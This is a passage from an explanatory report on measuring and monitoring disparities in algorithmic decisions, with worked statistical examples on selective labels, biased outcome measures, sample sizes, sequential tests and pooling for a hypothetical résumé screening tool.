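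The evidence is mixed on how much error comes from using only the outcomes that can be seen. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers systematically misstated how accurate and fair credit models were for all applicants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found much less distortion in New York City's bail system. They trained a model on past cases and estimated that it would recommend release for White defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. A calculation using only released defendants gave a figure just 1.2 points lower. But New York's judges released 73% of defendants, while LendingClub's 2012 records show outcomes for only 14% of applications, so the New York result offers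 little reassurance to an organisation that refuses most people.

### Late outcomes

Suppose the résumé tool screens an applicant in January, the applicant starts work in March, and a six-month probation ends in September. If the tool began misjudging women in January, the first evidence from job performance would arrive eight months later. If the developer replaced the model in May, that evidence would be about a version no longer in use.

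Loans take even longer. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examined applications for three-year loans made between 2021 and 2023, the last of which run until late 2026. A lender that measures default rates before all its loans have ended can find a false gap between groups if it counts only the finished ones. Suppose it made 1,000 loans to each of two groups, and 40 borrowers in each group default within a year. Another 60 borrowers in group A and 160 in group B repay early. The default rate among finished loans is then 40% for group A and 20% for group B, but among all loans it is 4% for both. The lender should compare loans of the same age and include unfinished ones in the count.

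### Outcomes that the decision changes

A correct warning can look like a false alarm when treatment prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital's system flags 100 patients from each of two groups, all of whom would get worse without treatment. Doctors treat 80 of those in group A and 40 of those in group B, and the treatment always succeeds. The records then show 80 apparent false alarms in group A and 40 in group B, although every warning was correct. An auditor would conclude that the system was less accurate for group A, when the real problem is that doctors acted on fewer of its warnings about group B.

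The hospital can avoid this by measuring accuracy during silent running, before anyone acts on the outputs. Afterwards it has to record who received treatment. Even with those records, it can't simply compare treated patients with untreated ones, because doctors choose whom to treat.

### Biased outcomes: health-care costs as a measure of need

Outcome data can be biased even when they arrive on time for everyone. If managers give women lower ratings than men for the same work, a résumé tool that accurately predicts those ratings will underrate women, and a calibration check against the ratings will not reveal the problem.

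*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a commercial system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The system didn't use race. It scored patients by predicting their medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically identified for enrolment, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th percentile.

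The researchers compared scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The system was roughly calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the system was badly biased when judged by health. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work demands, and to discrimination and mistrust in the health system.

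To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Doctors' reviews corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

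The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data of about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then changed the target to a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They tested this on existing data, and the article doesn't report whether it affected patients' care. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, now recommends a warning wherever an outcome label has a high risk of bias, and includes cost as a stand-in for need among its examples of labels.

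The system would have passed a check that compared its predictions only with the outcome it was built to predict. The researchers found the problem because they had a second measure of the same thing. They also had to check that the extra care had not improved patients' health enough to distort the comparison.

### Accepting some refused applicants at random

The most direct way to learn about refused applicants is to accept a few of them. Suppose the lender in the earlier table approves 30 of the 600 refused applicants in each group, chosen by lottery. About 7 of the 30 should repay in group A and 22 in group B. The 95% intervals for the repayment rates are wide, at roughly 12% to 41% and 56% to 86%, but they don't overlap. The lender would then have strong evidence that it is turning away many more good borrowers in group B than in group A. The lottery would also lead to about 31 defaults,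 which harm the borrowers as well as the lender.

Lending to some applicants who would otherwise be refused works only if the lender chooses them truly at random and then treats them like any other borrowers. If staff can veto the worst-looking cases, the sample will make refused applicants seem more likely to repay than they are. An employer can easily interview rejected applicants, but this shows only what interviewers think of them. To see their job performance, the employer has to hire them. Courts can hardly use this method, because they would have to release defendants at random.

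*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tested a less random version on a large firm's recruiting data. Its résumé screener gives what MIT Sloan describes as an "exploration bonus" to candidates about whom the firm knows least. The screener chose a more diverse group for interview than the firm's existing practice did, and those candidates had a higher chance of eventually being hired. But people chosen for being unusual don't represent everyone the firm rejects, so their results can't simply replace those of a random sample.

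### Using differences between decision-makers

Some organisations already have a natural experiment, such as a lender that assigns applications to loan officers at random. Suppose one officer approves 70% of applicants, another 80% and a third 90%, and their borrowers default at rates of 12%, 14% and 16%. Extending this trend to 100% approval gives an estimated default rate of 18% for all applicants. The lender can repeat this for each group.

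Arnold and colleagues used the same idea for their New York estimate, with 595,186 cases and 268 judges. In a later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), they used it to correct a model for the missing outcomes and to remove the racial gap among equally risky defendants. The corrected model's mean squared error was 12.1% lower than a conventional model's. The method assumes that cases reach decision-makers roughly at random and that the line continues beyond the most lenient of them. Extending the line from 90% to 100% is reasonable, but a lender whose most lenient officer approves 20% of applicants would have to extend it too far to trust the result.

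Comparing decision-makers also can't reveal anything about people whom they all refuse. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) considers using agreement among experts as a substitute for the missing outcome, but warns that experts who agree may not be correct. A résumé tool makes this problem worse because it applies one cut-off to everyone, which removes the variation between recruiters. The employer could restore some variation by lowering the cut-off for a random share of applications.

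A randomised trial can show whether a tool changes a gap between groups even if the size of the gap stays unknown. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares human decisions made with and without AI advice. Suppose a lender randomly splits 2,000 applicants from group B into two halves. Officers working alone approve 300 people who repay, and officers with AI advice approve 340. Both halves contain about the same number of creditworthy people, so the officers with AI advice refused about 40 fewer of them, whatever the total. The method assumes that a borrower's repayment doesn't depend on whether the officer had AI advice. For an AI that decides alone, the data give only a range, which widens with the share of applicants whom the AI would approve but the officers refused.

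### Early outcomes and expert review

A deployer that can't wait for the final outcome can track an earlier one, such as a missed loan payment in the first three months. This assumes that the early sign means the same thing in each group. Suppose 10% of borrowers in both groups eventually default, and all of them miss an early payment. Another 10% in group A and 30% in group B miss one and catch up, perhaps because more people in group B have irregular wages. The early measure is then 20% for group A and 40% for group B, although their final default rates are equal. The lender can check the assumption on older loans by comparing early and final outcomes within each group.

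Expert review can cover people the system refused. The employer could have two experienced recruiters read 100 rejected résumés from men and 100 from women, with names and the tool's decisions removed, and judge who deserved an interview. The result is only as reliable as their judgement, as Amsterdam found when it relied on investigators' opinions about who had been wrongly flagged. If the recruiters wrongly mark applicants down for employment gaps, as the tool does, they will confirm its errors. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that ordinary records can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. It suggests consulting specialists, running dedicated experiments or comparing the label with another measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

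### Estimating performance without outcomes

Several statistical methods are meant to estimate performance before any outcomes arrive. One, importance weighting, adjusts old test results to match the current mix of applicants. Suppose the résumé tool correctly judged 90% of people with long work histories in the test and 70% of those with short ones. If 80% of the test group had long histories, the tool's overall accuracy was 86%. If only half of the employer's applicants have long histories, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%.

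The estimate depends on the tool still being right 70% of the time for people with short histories. If the job has changed and the true figure is now 50%, overall accuracy is 70%, but the method still gives 80%. More data on applicants and scores can't reveal the error, because those data would look the same either way. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such methods under strong assumptions about where a change comes from. The paper tries to relax those assumptions by handling changes in the population and faults in the data together.

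Comparing groups requires a further assumption about how inputs relate to outcomes. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains how this relation can differ between groups. For example, a two-year employment gap may be a weaker predictor of a woman's future performance if it was parental leave. An estimate that pools men and women would miss this difference.

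Lenders have long used a related technique called reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes with predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show what happens to a comparison of two groups' repayment rates:

estimated gap = true gap + (refusal rate × prediction error in group B) − (refusal rate × prediction error in group A).

In the lender's table, 50% of group A and 80% of group B would repay, a true gap of 30 points. Suppose the lender's model predicts that 23% of refused applicants in each group would repay. That is correct for group A but 50 points too low for group B. The estimated gap is then 30 + 0.6 × (−50) − 0 = 0, so the technique hides the true gap completely.

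Reject inference has also had limited success in improving credit models, its original purpose. In simulations where the recorded data fully explained who was accepted, the method in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) recovered 22% to 36% of the performance that models lost by training only on accepted applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, over repeated retraining, such methods can raise accuracy while causing a collapse in recall, the share of true cases a model identifies.

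Records of rejected applicants and borrowers can also be hard to compare. *Hidden Tails* notes that LendingClub's file on rejected applicants gives the amount they asked for, while its file on borrowers may give a smaller amount set by the lender. A model trained on one file and applied to the other can treat that difference as a difference between applicants. A lender that estimates missing outcomes should at least record both groups in the same way and check its predictions for each protected group against a random sample of refused applicants.

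## How can a real disparity be told from chance?

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the employer in the résumé example in one month, and the tool passes 100 of the men and 80 of the women. The impact ratio for that month is 0.80. The employer also wants to know whether the tool would keep passing women at a lower rate if it went on screening the same kind of applicants, or whether that month's gap was due to chance. How well the employer can tell depends mostly on how many people applied.

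### The range around one month's ratio

A 95% confidence interval gives the long-run ratios that fit the month's figures reasonably well. The usual method for a ratio has three steps:

1. Calculate the standard error of the ratio's logarithm: √[(1 − men's pass rate) ÷ men who passed + (1 − women's pass rate) ÷ women who passed]. Here it is √(0.80 ÷ 100 + 0.84 ÷ 80) = 0.136.
2. Turn it into a multiplier: e^(1.96 × 0.136) = 1.306.
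3. Divide and multiply the ratio by it: 0.80 ÷ 1.306 = 0.61, and 0.80 × 1.306 = 1.04.

The month's figures therefore fit a tool that passes women at about three-fifths of the men's rate, and also one that slightly favours women.

The formula assumes that each application is separate evidence. If the 1,000 applications came from 500 people who each applied twice and got the same answer both times, the employer has half as much evidence, and the interval widens to between 0.55 and 1.17. An employer should therefore count people rather than applications where it can.

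### How many applicants a check needs

An employer can also work out in advance how many applicants it needs to detect a gap of a given size. If *m* and *w* are the long-run pass rates for men and women, the number needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*m*(1 − *m*) + *w*(1 − *w*)] ÷ (*m* − *w*)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, known as 80% power. For rates of 20% and 16%, the result is 7.85 × 0.2944 ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,440 men and 1,440 women. The employer needs nearly three months to collect that many applicants. A test on one month's applicants would detect the gap only 38% of the time.

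| Women's pass rate, if men's is 20% | Impact ratio | Needed in each group | Months at 500 of each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 200 | Less than 1 |
| 12% | 0.60 | 330 | Less than 1 |
| 16% | 0.80 | 1,440 | 3 |
| 18% | 0.90 | 6,040 | 12 |
| 19% | 0.95 | 24,600 | 49 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed to detect it. A shop that receives 20 applications a month from each sex would need six years to detect a ratio of 0.80, and its tool would probably change several times in that time. For an employer of that size, figures combined across the developer's customers are likely to be more informative than its own.

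The same problem arises with small groups at large employers. Suppose 500 applicants a month belong to the ethnic majority and 50 to a minority, with pass rates of 20% and 16%. The confidence interval for one month's ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.55. To detect this gap reliably, the employer would need about 740 minority applicants, or 15 months of data, even with ten times as many majority applicants for comparison.

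If only 5 older women from that minority apply each month, the employer would need 11 years to reach the minimum of 660. More majority applicants would barely help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the small group. Whoever monitors the system can report results for such a group, but saying they found no disparity would be misleading when they had almost no chance of finding one.

Large employers can have the opposite problem. With 100,000 applicants in each group, a difference between selection rates of 20% and 19.5% is very unlikely to be chance, but the ratio is 0.98. The American guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC has voted to rescind, allowed for both situations. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio above four-fifths could still count as adverse impact if the difference was significant "in both statistical and practical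 terms". A larger difference might not count if it rested on small numbers and was not statistically significant. The distinction is useful even without the rule, because a test shows whether a gap is likely to be real, but someone still has to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

### Why repeated checks mislead

When there is no real disparity, a test at the 5% level still gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If an employer runs the test every month on that month's new applicants, the tests are independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% over a year and 71% over two years.

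Adding each month's applicants to a running total and testing the total reduces the problem, because consecutive totals share most of their data. Twelve such tests still give a false alarm roughly 20% of the time. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* that an ordinary interval eventually fails if someone keeps recalculating it. In their example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the interval is certain to exclude the coin's true average at some point.

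Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many times does. Ten independent comparisons in one month give a 40% chance of at least one.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 12 monthly tests, each uses a significance level of 0.42%. The chance of a false alarm during the year is then at most 5%, but the chance of detecting a real gap of 4 percentage points in any given month drops from 38% to 11%. The methods below are meant to limit false alarms without losing so much sensitivity.

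### Fixed windows

A fixed-window monitor calculates the measure and its interval separately for each period, such as a month. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking models that run on the company's cloud service, works this way. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, from Amazon's cloud division, explains when the tool raises an alert:

1. The user sets an allowed range for the measure.
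2. The tool estimates an interval by bootstrapping. It draws records from the window at random, with repeats, recalculates the measure many times and uses the spread of the results.
3. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

Suppose the employer allows ratios from 0.80 to 1.25. The interval of 0.61 to 1.04 overlaps that range, so the monitor raises no alert. With 500 applicants of each sex and a 20% pass rate for men, the observed ratio would have to fall to 0.59 before the entire interval lay below 0.80. False alarms would be extremely rare if men and women really had equal pass rates, but the monitor would miss many real disparities.

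An overlap between the interval and the allowed range doesn't mean that the live value is likely to be within the range, although AWS interprets it that way. For example, an interval from 0.55 to 0.81 overlaps an allowed range that starts at 0.80, but most of the interval lies below 0.80. A deployer using this method should read the absence of an alert as "not enough evidence" and look at the interval itself.

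Amazon closed SageMaker Model Monitor, the service that runs these checks, to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A window monitor forgets each month's result when the next month begins. If women do slightly worse every month, it may never raise an alert. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the small excesses instead:

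new score = old score + this month's gap − allowance, or 0 if that is negative.

The gap is the men's pass rate minus the women's, in percentage points. The allowance stops ordinary variation from accumulating and is often set at half the gap the employer wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set limit.

Suppose the tool begins the year with equal long-run pass rates, and women start to do worse in March. The employer wants to detect a gap of 4 points, so it sets the allowance at 2 points. It sets the limit at 5 points. These invented results are for 500 men and 500 women a month:

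| Month | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio, women to men | Gap (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 101 | 98 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0 |
| February | 97 | 102 | 1.05 | −1.0 | 0 |
| March | 103 | 88 | 0.85 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| April | 98 | 81 | 0.83 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| May | 101 | 80 | 0.79 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| June | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 6.6 |

In January the calculation is 0 + 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, so the score is set to 0. In April the score is 1.0 + 3.4 − 2 = 2.4. It exceeds 5 in June, so the chart raises an alarm. None of the six months shows a statistically significant difference when tested separately.

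This chart detects only a disadvantage to women, so the employer needs a second one with the signs reversed to detect a disadvantage to men. The employer also has to choose a baseline. If it charts changes from the developer's test result instead of from zero, the chart won't show a gap that already existed in the test.

In the 2026 evaluation of post-processing corrections, Narla tested a CUSUM monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset. The monitor used an allowance of 11 points (a 10-point target plus 1 point of slack) and a limit of 10 points. A simulated shift moved each corrected model 60% of the way back to its original gap. The monitor flagged nine models within two steps because the correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into the shift. It never flagged the remaining seven, including one whose gap grew from 1 point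 to nearly 13 before the simulation ended.

These results show that the arithmetic works on an artificial shift, but they don't show how the monitor would perform on live data. The settings would also be a poor choice for the résumé tool. If it passed 20% of men and 10% of women, the impact ratio would be 0.50, but a steady 10-point gap would never exceed the 11-point allowance. An employer with low pass rates has to set its limits in proportion to them.

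### Setting the alarm limit

A lower limit catches a real disparity sooner and causes more false alarms. For a CUSUM chart, the employer can estimate both effects with a standard approximation. The average number of months before an alarm is

(e^(−2*ab*) + 2*ab* − 1) ÷ (2*a*²).

Here *a* is the true gap minus the allowance, divided by the standard deviation of the monthly gap. With 500 applicants of each sex, that standard deviation is about 2.5 points. The other term, *b*, is the limit divided by the same 2.5 points, plus 1.166. If there is no gap, *a* = (0 − 2) ÷ 2.5 = −0.8, and for a true gap of 4 points it is 0.8. Three possible limits give these averages:

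| Limit (points) | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a 4-point gap | Women affected before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 22 months | 2.0 months | 39 |
| 5 | 10 years | 3.2 months | 64 |
| 7.5 | 51 years | 4.4 months | 89 |

The last column counts the women who failed but would have passed at the men's rate. They make up 4% of the 500 women, or 20 a month. Lowering the limit from 5 to 2.5 points would prevent about 25 of these failures each time a disparity of this size appeared, but the employer would have a false alarm roughly every two years instead of every ten.

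If an alarm only means that an analyst examines the records for a few days, the lower limit is probably the better choice. If an alarm would suspend the tool, a higher limit is easier to justify. An employer can use both limits on the same chart.

Running more charts also produces more false alarms. Ten independent charts with a 5-point limit would together produce about one a year. The detection time applies to a gap that opens suddenly and stays at 4 points, so a gap that grows slowly will take longer to detect.

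### Testing by betting

With a sequential test, the employer can check the data as often as it likes and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough, because the error rate covers the whole sequence of checks. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) bases its version on an imaginary gambler who doubts that the system is fair.

The gambler starts with $1. Before each round, the employer pairs one man with one woman without knowing their results. Count a pass as 1 and a rejection as 0, and let *λ* be the share of the money that the gambler bets on the man doing better. After each pair,

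new amount = old amount × [1 + *λ* × (man's result − woman's result)].

If the tool has equal pass rates, the bets neither gain nor lose money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The employer can therefore declare a disparity when the amount reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. To limit that chance to 1%, it would wait for $100.

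Take a month in which the tool passes 100 of 500 men and 80 of 500 women, and suppose the gambler always bets a tenth of the money:

| Result of the pair | Number of pairs | Effect on the money |
|---|---|---|
| Only the man passes | 84 | × 1.1 each time |
| Only the woman passes | 64 | × 0.9 each time |
| Both pass | 16 | None |
| Neither passes | 336 | None |

The gambler ends the month with 1.1⁸⁴ × 0.9⁶⁴ = $3.54. A second month with the same results would bring the total to $12.50 and a third to $44, so the total would pass the $20 alarm level during the third month. If the women's pass rate had fallen to 10%, the same bets would typically reach $20 after about 340 pairs, within the first month. If equal numbers of men and women had passed, the gambler would have lost money.

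A fixed bet is easy to calculate by hand, but it works best only for a gap of a particular size and direction. Chugg and colleagues' method adjusts each bet according to earlier results, and can bet on either group. The expected number of pairs it needs grows roughly with 1 ÷ (gap)², so it also needs about four times as many applicants to detect a gap half as large.

A deployer that doesn't care about very small gaps can set a tolerance and split the starting money equally between two games, one for each direction. In each game, the gambler wins only if the gap exceeds the tolerance. But this slows detection. With a tolerance of 2 points and a true gap of 4, the test takes at least four times as long as with no tolerance.

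The test also works if a disparity begins partway through and lasts, but it may miss one that disappears after a month. The monitor requires that one applicant's result not affect another's. If the tool ranks applicants and passes a fixed number for each vacancy, one person's success reduces the others' chances, and the employer may have to treat each vacancy as a single unit.

Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and health-insurance data. They measured equality of opportunity, which compares selection rates among people who really had the favourable outcome, so they needed true outcomes as well as decisions. They compared the method with a conventional test repeated after each batch of data. Without a correction for repetition, the conventional test was sometimes faster, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. With a correction, it stayed within the intended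 false alarm rate on stable data but was slower than the betting method. When the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, even the corrected test sometimes exceeded the intended rate, while the betting method did not.

These are benchmark datasets, and nobody was making decisions about the people in them. Still, an employer that wants to check its results every week can defend a betting test more easily than a weekly significance test.

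### Intervals for one moment and for all times

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals designed so that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all of them contain the true value. Henzinger and colleagues use this idea in runtime monitors, small programs that update an estimate after every event in a running system. They distinguish two guarantees:

- A pointwise guarantee applies to one moment. On any date chosen in advance, the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.
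- A uniform guarantee applies to all times together. There is a 95% chance that the interval never excludes the true value, however long the monitor runs.

An annual report needs only a pointwise guarantee. An employer that will act on the first bad result needs a uniform one.

The simplest version of their monitor applies when it can see every relevant event. After *t* pairs of applicants, the pointwise margin of error for a difference in pass rates is

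√[(2 ÷ *t*) × ln(2 ÷ *δ*)],

where *δ* is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. With *v* = 4*t*, the uniform margin is

(1 ÷ *t*) × √{1.064*v* × [2 ln(π ln(*v*) ÷ √6) + ln(2 ÷ *δ*)]}.

These formulas give the following margins for the résumé tool. The first row is an ordinary interval for comparison.

| Interval | After 500 pairs | After 6,000 pairs (one year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at rates of 20% and 16% | ±4.8 points | ±1.4 points |
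| Pointwise monitor | ±12.1 points | ±3.5 points |
| Uniform monitor | ±26.5 points | ±7.9 points |

The uniform monitor would need about 24,000 pairs, or four years of applications, before its margin was as small as the 4-point gap. Much of this delay comes from the monitor's formula rather than from the guarantee that it holds at all times. The formula has to work for any pass rates, including ones near 50%, where results vary most. The betting test also holds at all times but needs far fewer applicants here, because the money changes only when two people in a pair get different results.

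The monitors depend on the assumption that the process is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. For lending, the states could be an applicant's group, the decision and whether the borrower repays. The probabilities needn't be known in advance, but they must stay the same, hence "static" in the title. If the developer updates the model in June, an average over the year will mix results from two different systems.

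Henzinger and colleagues measure fairness on the sequence of events that actually occurs, rather than on an average over all the sequences that could have occurred. In their example, one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another lands tails 90% of the time. If someone picks a coin at random and then tosses only that coin, the process is fair when averaged over both possible picks, but every actual run is heavily biased. Similarly, an employer that chose at random between a tool biased against women and one biased against men would still discriminate.

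The researchers tested only the pointwise monitors, using simulated loans and college admissions. The admissions test measured how much money qualified students had to spend to reach the college's cut-off. The estimates centred on the true values, and each update took between 13 and 54 millionths of a second on average, so the monitors are fast enough to check every decision.

The monitor performed much worse when it couldn't observe some of the states, such as applicants' credit scores. It then needed an upper limit on how long the starting conditions continue to affect the system, and the safe limit for the lending example was about 170,000 steps. After about 700 million steps, the interval still covered every possible value. Reducing the margin for the difference in approval rates from 100 percentage points to 10 would take about a trillion observations. A monitor with a mathematical guarantee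 can therefore be useless in practice if the deployer keeps poor records.

### FairMon

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making runtime monitors easier to write and read. Its tool lets a user state a fairness measure in a few lines of code and plots the measure live, with a red bar whenever it crosses a threshold. The rule for equal selection rates fits on one line. New commands cut one specification for COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, from 30 lines to 13. Shorter rules are easier for a lawyer or manager to check against the organisation's chosen measure.

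The researchers also connected FairMon to a European Union database in which large online platforms report their content-moderation decisions, and compared the Google Play Store's decisions for December 2025 by language. Automated systems consistently made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content. The share for German varied widely, often falling below 80% and approaching 100% at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect a shortage of moderators for some languages. The weekend pattern fits a staffing explanation, but the chart can't show whether people whose content was moderated automatically got worse decisions.

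FairMon compares its estimates with a threshold and does not account for chance. It has a setting called "confidence", which does not produce a confidence interval. The setting controls how strongly the tool pulls an estimate towards a value that the user chose in advance. The usual formula for this kind of smoothing is

smoothed rate = (number passed + *k* × chosen rate) ÷ (number of applicants + *k*).

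Suppose 10 of 50 men and 5 of 50 women pass, the chosen rate is 20% and *k* is 50. The smoothed rates are 20% for men and (5 + 10) ÷ 100 = 15% for women, so smoothing shrinks the gap from 10 points to 5. This prevents a handful of early results from triggering an alarm, but it can also hide a real disparity in a small group for a long time. FairMon would be a good display for an employer's results if the employer added one of the error-controlled tests above.

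### When the model keeps changing

Most of these methods become harder to use if the developer updates the model every few months, because each new version leaves less relevant data. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask whether an auditor can examine the current model and a set of possible replacements together. The model's owner tells the auditor what kind of replacement it is considering, such as a neural network. The auditor then uses a sample of the current model's decisions to find replacements with the same gap between groups.

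The paper calls these samples "labelled", but the labels are the model's own decisions. The auditor doesn't have to know who would have done the job well. If there are *N* possible replacements, the number of samples needed is of the order of

(18 ÷ *ε*²) × ln(8*N* ÷ *δ*),

where *ε* is the permitted error in the gap and *δ* is the chance of exceeding it. For 100 replacements, an error of 4 points and a 5% risk, this gives about 109,000 samples. The number of replacements has little effect, since 10,000 of them would raise the figure only to about 161,000. Precision matters much more, and halving the permitted error quadruples the sample.

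For an unlimited set of replacement models, Ajarra and Basu define the SP dimension, which reflects how many different patterns of treatment across the two groups the models can produce. The number of samples required grows with this dimension, and it also rises when one group is small. If 10% of the sample comes from one group instead of 50%, their upper bound on the number required is 2.8 times as high. If the models are so flexible that a related measure of complexity is infinite, no number of samples is enough.

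These are worst-case bounds, and real audits may need far less data. The researchers tested their method with 1,000 samples from each of two datasets, replacing a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. They write that the error in the estimated gap stayed below 0.5 percentage points, but their results table lists errors of 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 for a dataset on students' grades. An error of 2.3 points is more than half the 4-point gap in the résumé example.

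The method could let a developer switch between approved models without a full new audit, but approval means only that the gap stays the same, so approved replacements for an unfair model are equally unfair. The result also applies only to the population the auditor sampled, so a deployer still has to monitor after the switch.

### How pooling hides or reverses a disparity

A deployer with too few applicants in each group can combine groups, jobs or locations to get larger numbers. This narrows the interval but can give a precise answer to the wrong question. Suppose the résumé tool screens for office and warehouse jobs:

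| | Men who passed | Women who passed | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 80 of 200 (40%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Warehouse | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 0.50 |
| All jobs | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 1.25 |

Women do worse in both kinds of job but better overall. The reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because more women apply for the office jobs, where the tool passes more people. More data wouldn't correct it. With ten times as many applicants in the same proportions, the employer would be even more confident in the misleading ratio of 1.25.

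Applicants compete for a particular job, so the comparisons within each job are the relevant ones here. The employer can still combine them for more statistical power. A standard method, the Mantel–Haenszel ratio, compares men and women within each job before adding up the results:

- Office: the women's term is 180 × 200 ÷ 800 = 45, and the men's is 80 × 600 ÷ 800 = 60.
- Warehouse: the women's term is 20 × 800 ÷ 1,200 = 13.3, and the men's is 80 × 400 ÷ 1,200 = 26.7.
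- Combined ratio: (45 + 13.3) ÷ (60 + 26.7) = 0.67.

For each job, the women's term is the number of women who passed times the number of male applicants, divided by the total number of applicants. The men's term is the number of men who passed times the number of female applicants, divided by the same total. The employer should also report the ratio for each job, because a combined figure can hide a job in which women do much worse than in the others.

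But dividing the data further can also hide some discrimination. If the tool itself steers women towards warehouse vacancies, comparing men and women within each vacancy would miss that steering.

Pooling can also hide a disparity that affects only people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose 500 people in each of four groups apply, and the tool passes 16% of younger men, 24% of younger women, 24% of older men and 16% of older women. Men and women both pass at 20%, and so do younger and older applicants. Separate checks by sex and by age would each give a ratio of 1.00, although older women pass at two-thirds the rate of older men.

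Very small groups can produce a large gap by chance, which is a problem when a monitor reports only the largest gap between any two groups. In the COMPAS data that Narla used for testing, one group had seven people and another had one. For one model, a common measure of the difference in error rates was 1.000, the worst possible value. The measure fell to 0.296 when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people.

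A minimum group size prevents one person's result from determining the main reported figure, but it also leaves people in smaller groups unmonitored. An employer can instead combine a small group's results over several years, separately for each version of the tool, and publish the uncertainty interval however wide it is. It can also test the tool with paired résumés, since that test doesn't depend on how many members of the group apply.

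## What should happen when monitoring finds a disparity?

The employer's cumulative-sum chart raised an alarm in June, when the résumé tool passed 100 of 500 men and 80 of 500 women. The chart doesn't show what caused the gap or whether it is lawful. The employer has to find out both, then choose a remedy that doesn't itself discriminate.

### Finding where the gap arises

A mistake in the records is the easiest explanation to rule out. Suppose the tool's export listed 12 women as "withdrawn" when they had passed. The women's true pass rate would be 92 ÷ 500 = 18.4%, and the impact ratio would be 0.92. The employer can catch such an error by comparing the export with the recruiters' interview lists.

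If the figures are right, the employer looks for the stage at which men's and women's results diverge. With full decision records, it can usually do this without the developer:

| Possible source | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Recalculate June's ratio from stored scores, using January's cut-off | The ratio returns to about 1 |
| Scoring | Run January's résumés through the tool again | Fewer of the same women pass |
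| Applicant pool | Compare applicants' backgrounds in January and June | The mix has changed, and similar applicants still pass at similar rates |
| Human overrides | Compare the tool's verdicts with the final decisions | The gap opens or widens after the verdict |

Suppose the cut-off hasn't changed, January's résumés get the same verdicts as before, and the gap exists before recruiters see anyone. But in March the employer began advertising through a return-to-work programme. The share of female applicants with a career break of more than 12 months rose from 10% to 30%, while the men's share stayed at 10%. June's results divide like this:

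| | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|
| No long break | 99 of 450 (22%) | 77 of 350 (22%) |
| Long break | 1 of 50 (2%) | 3 of 150 (2%) |
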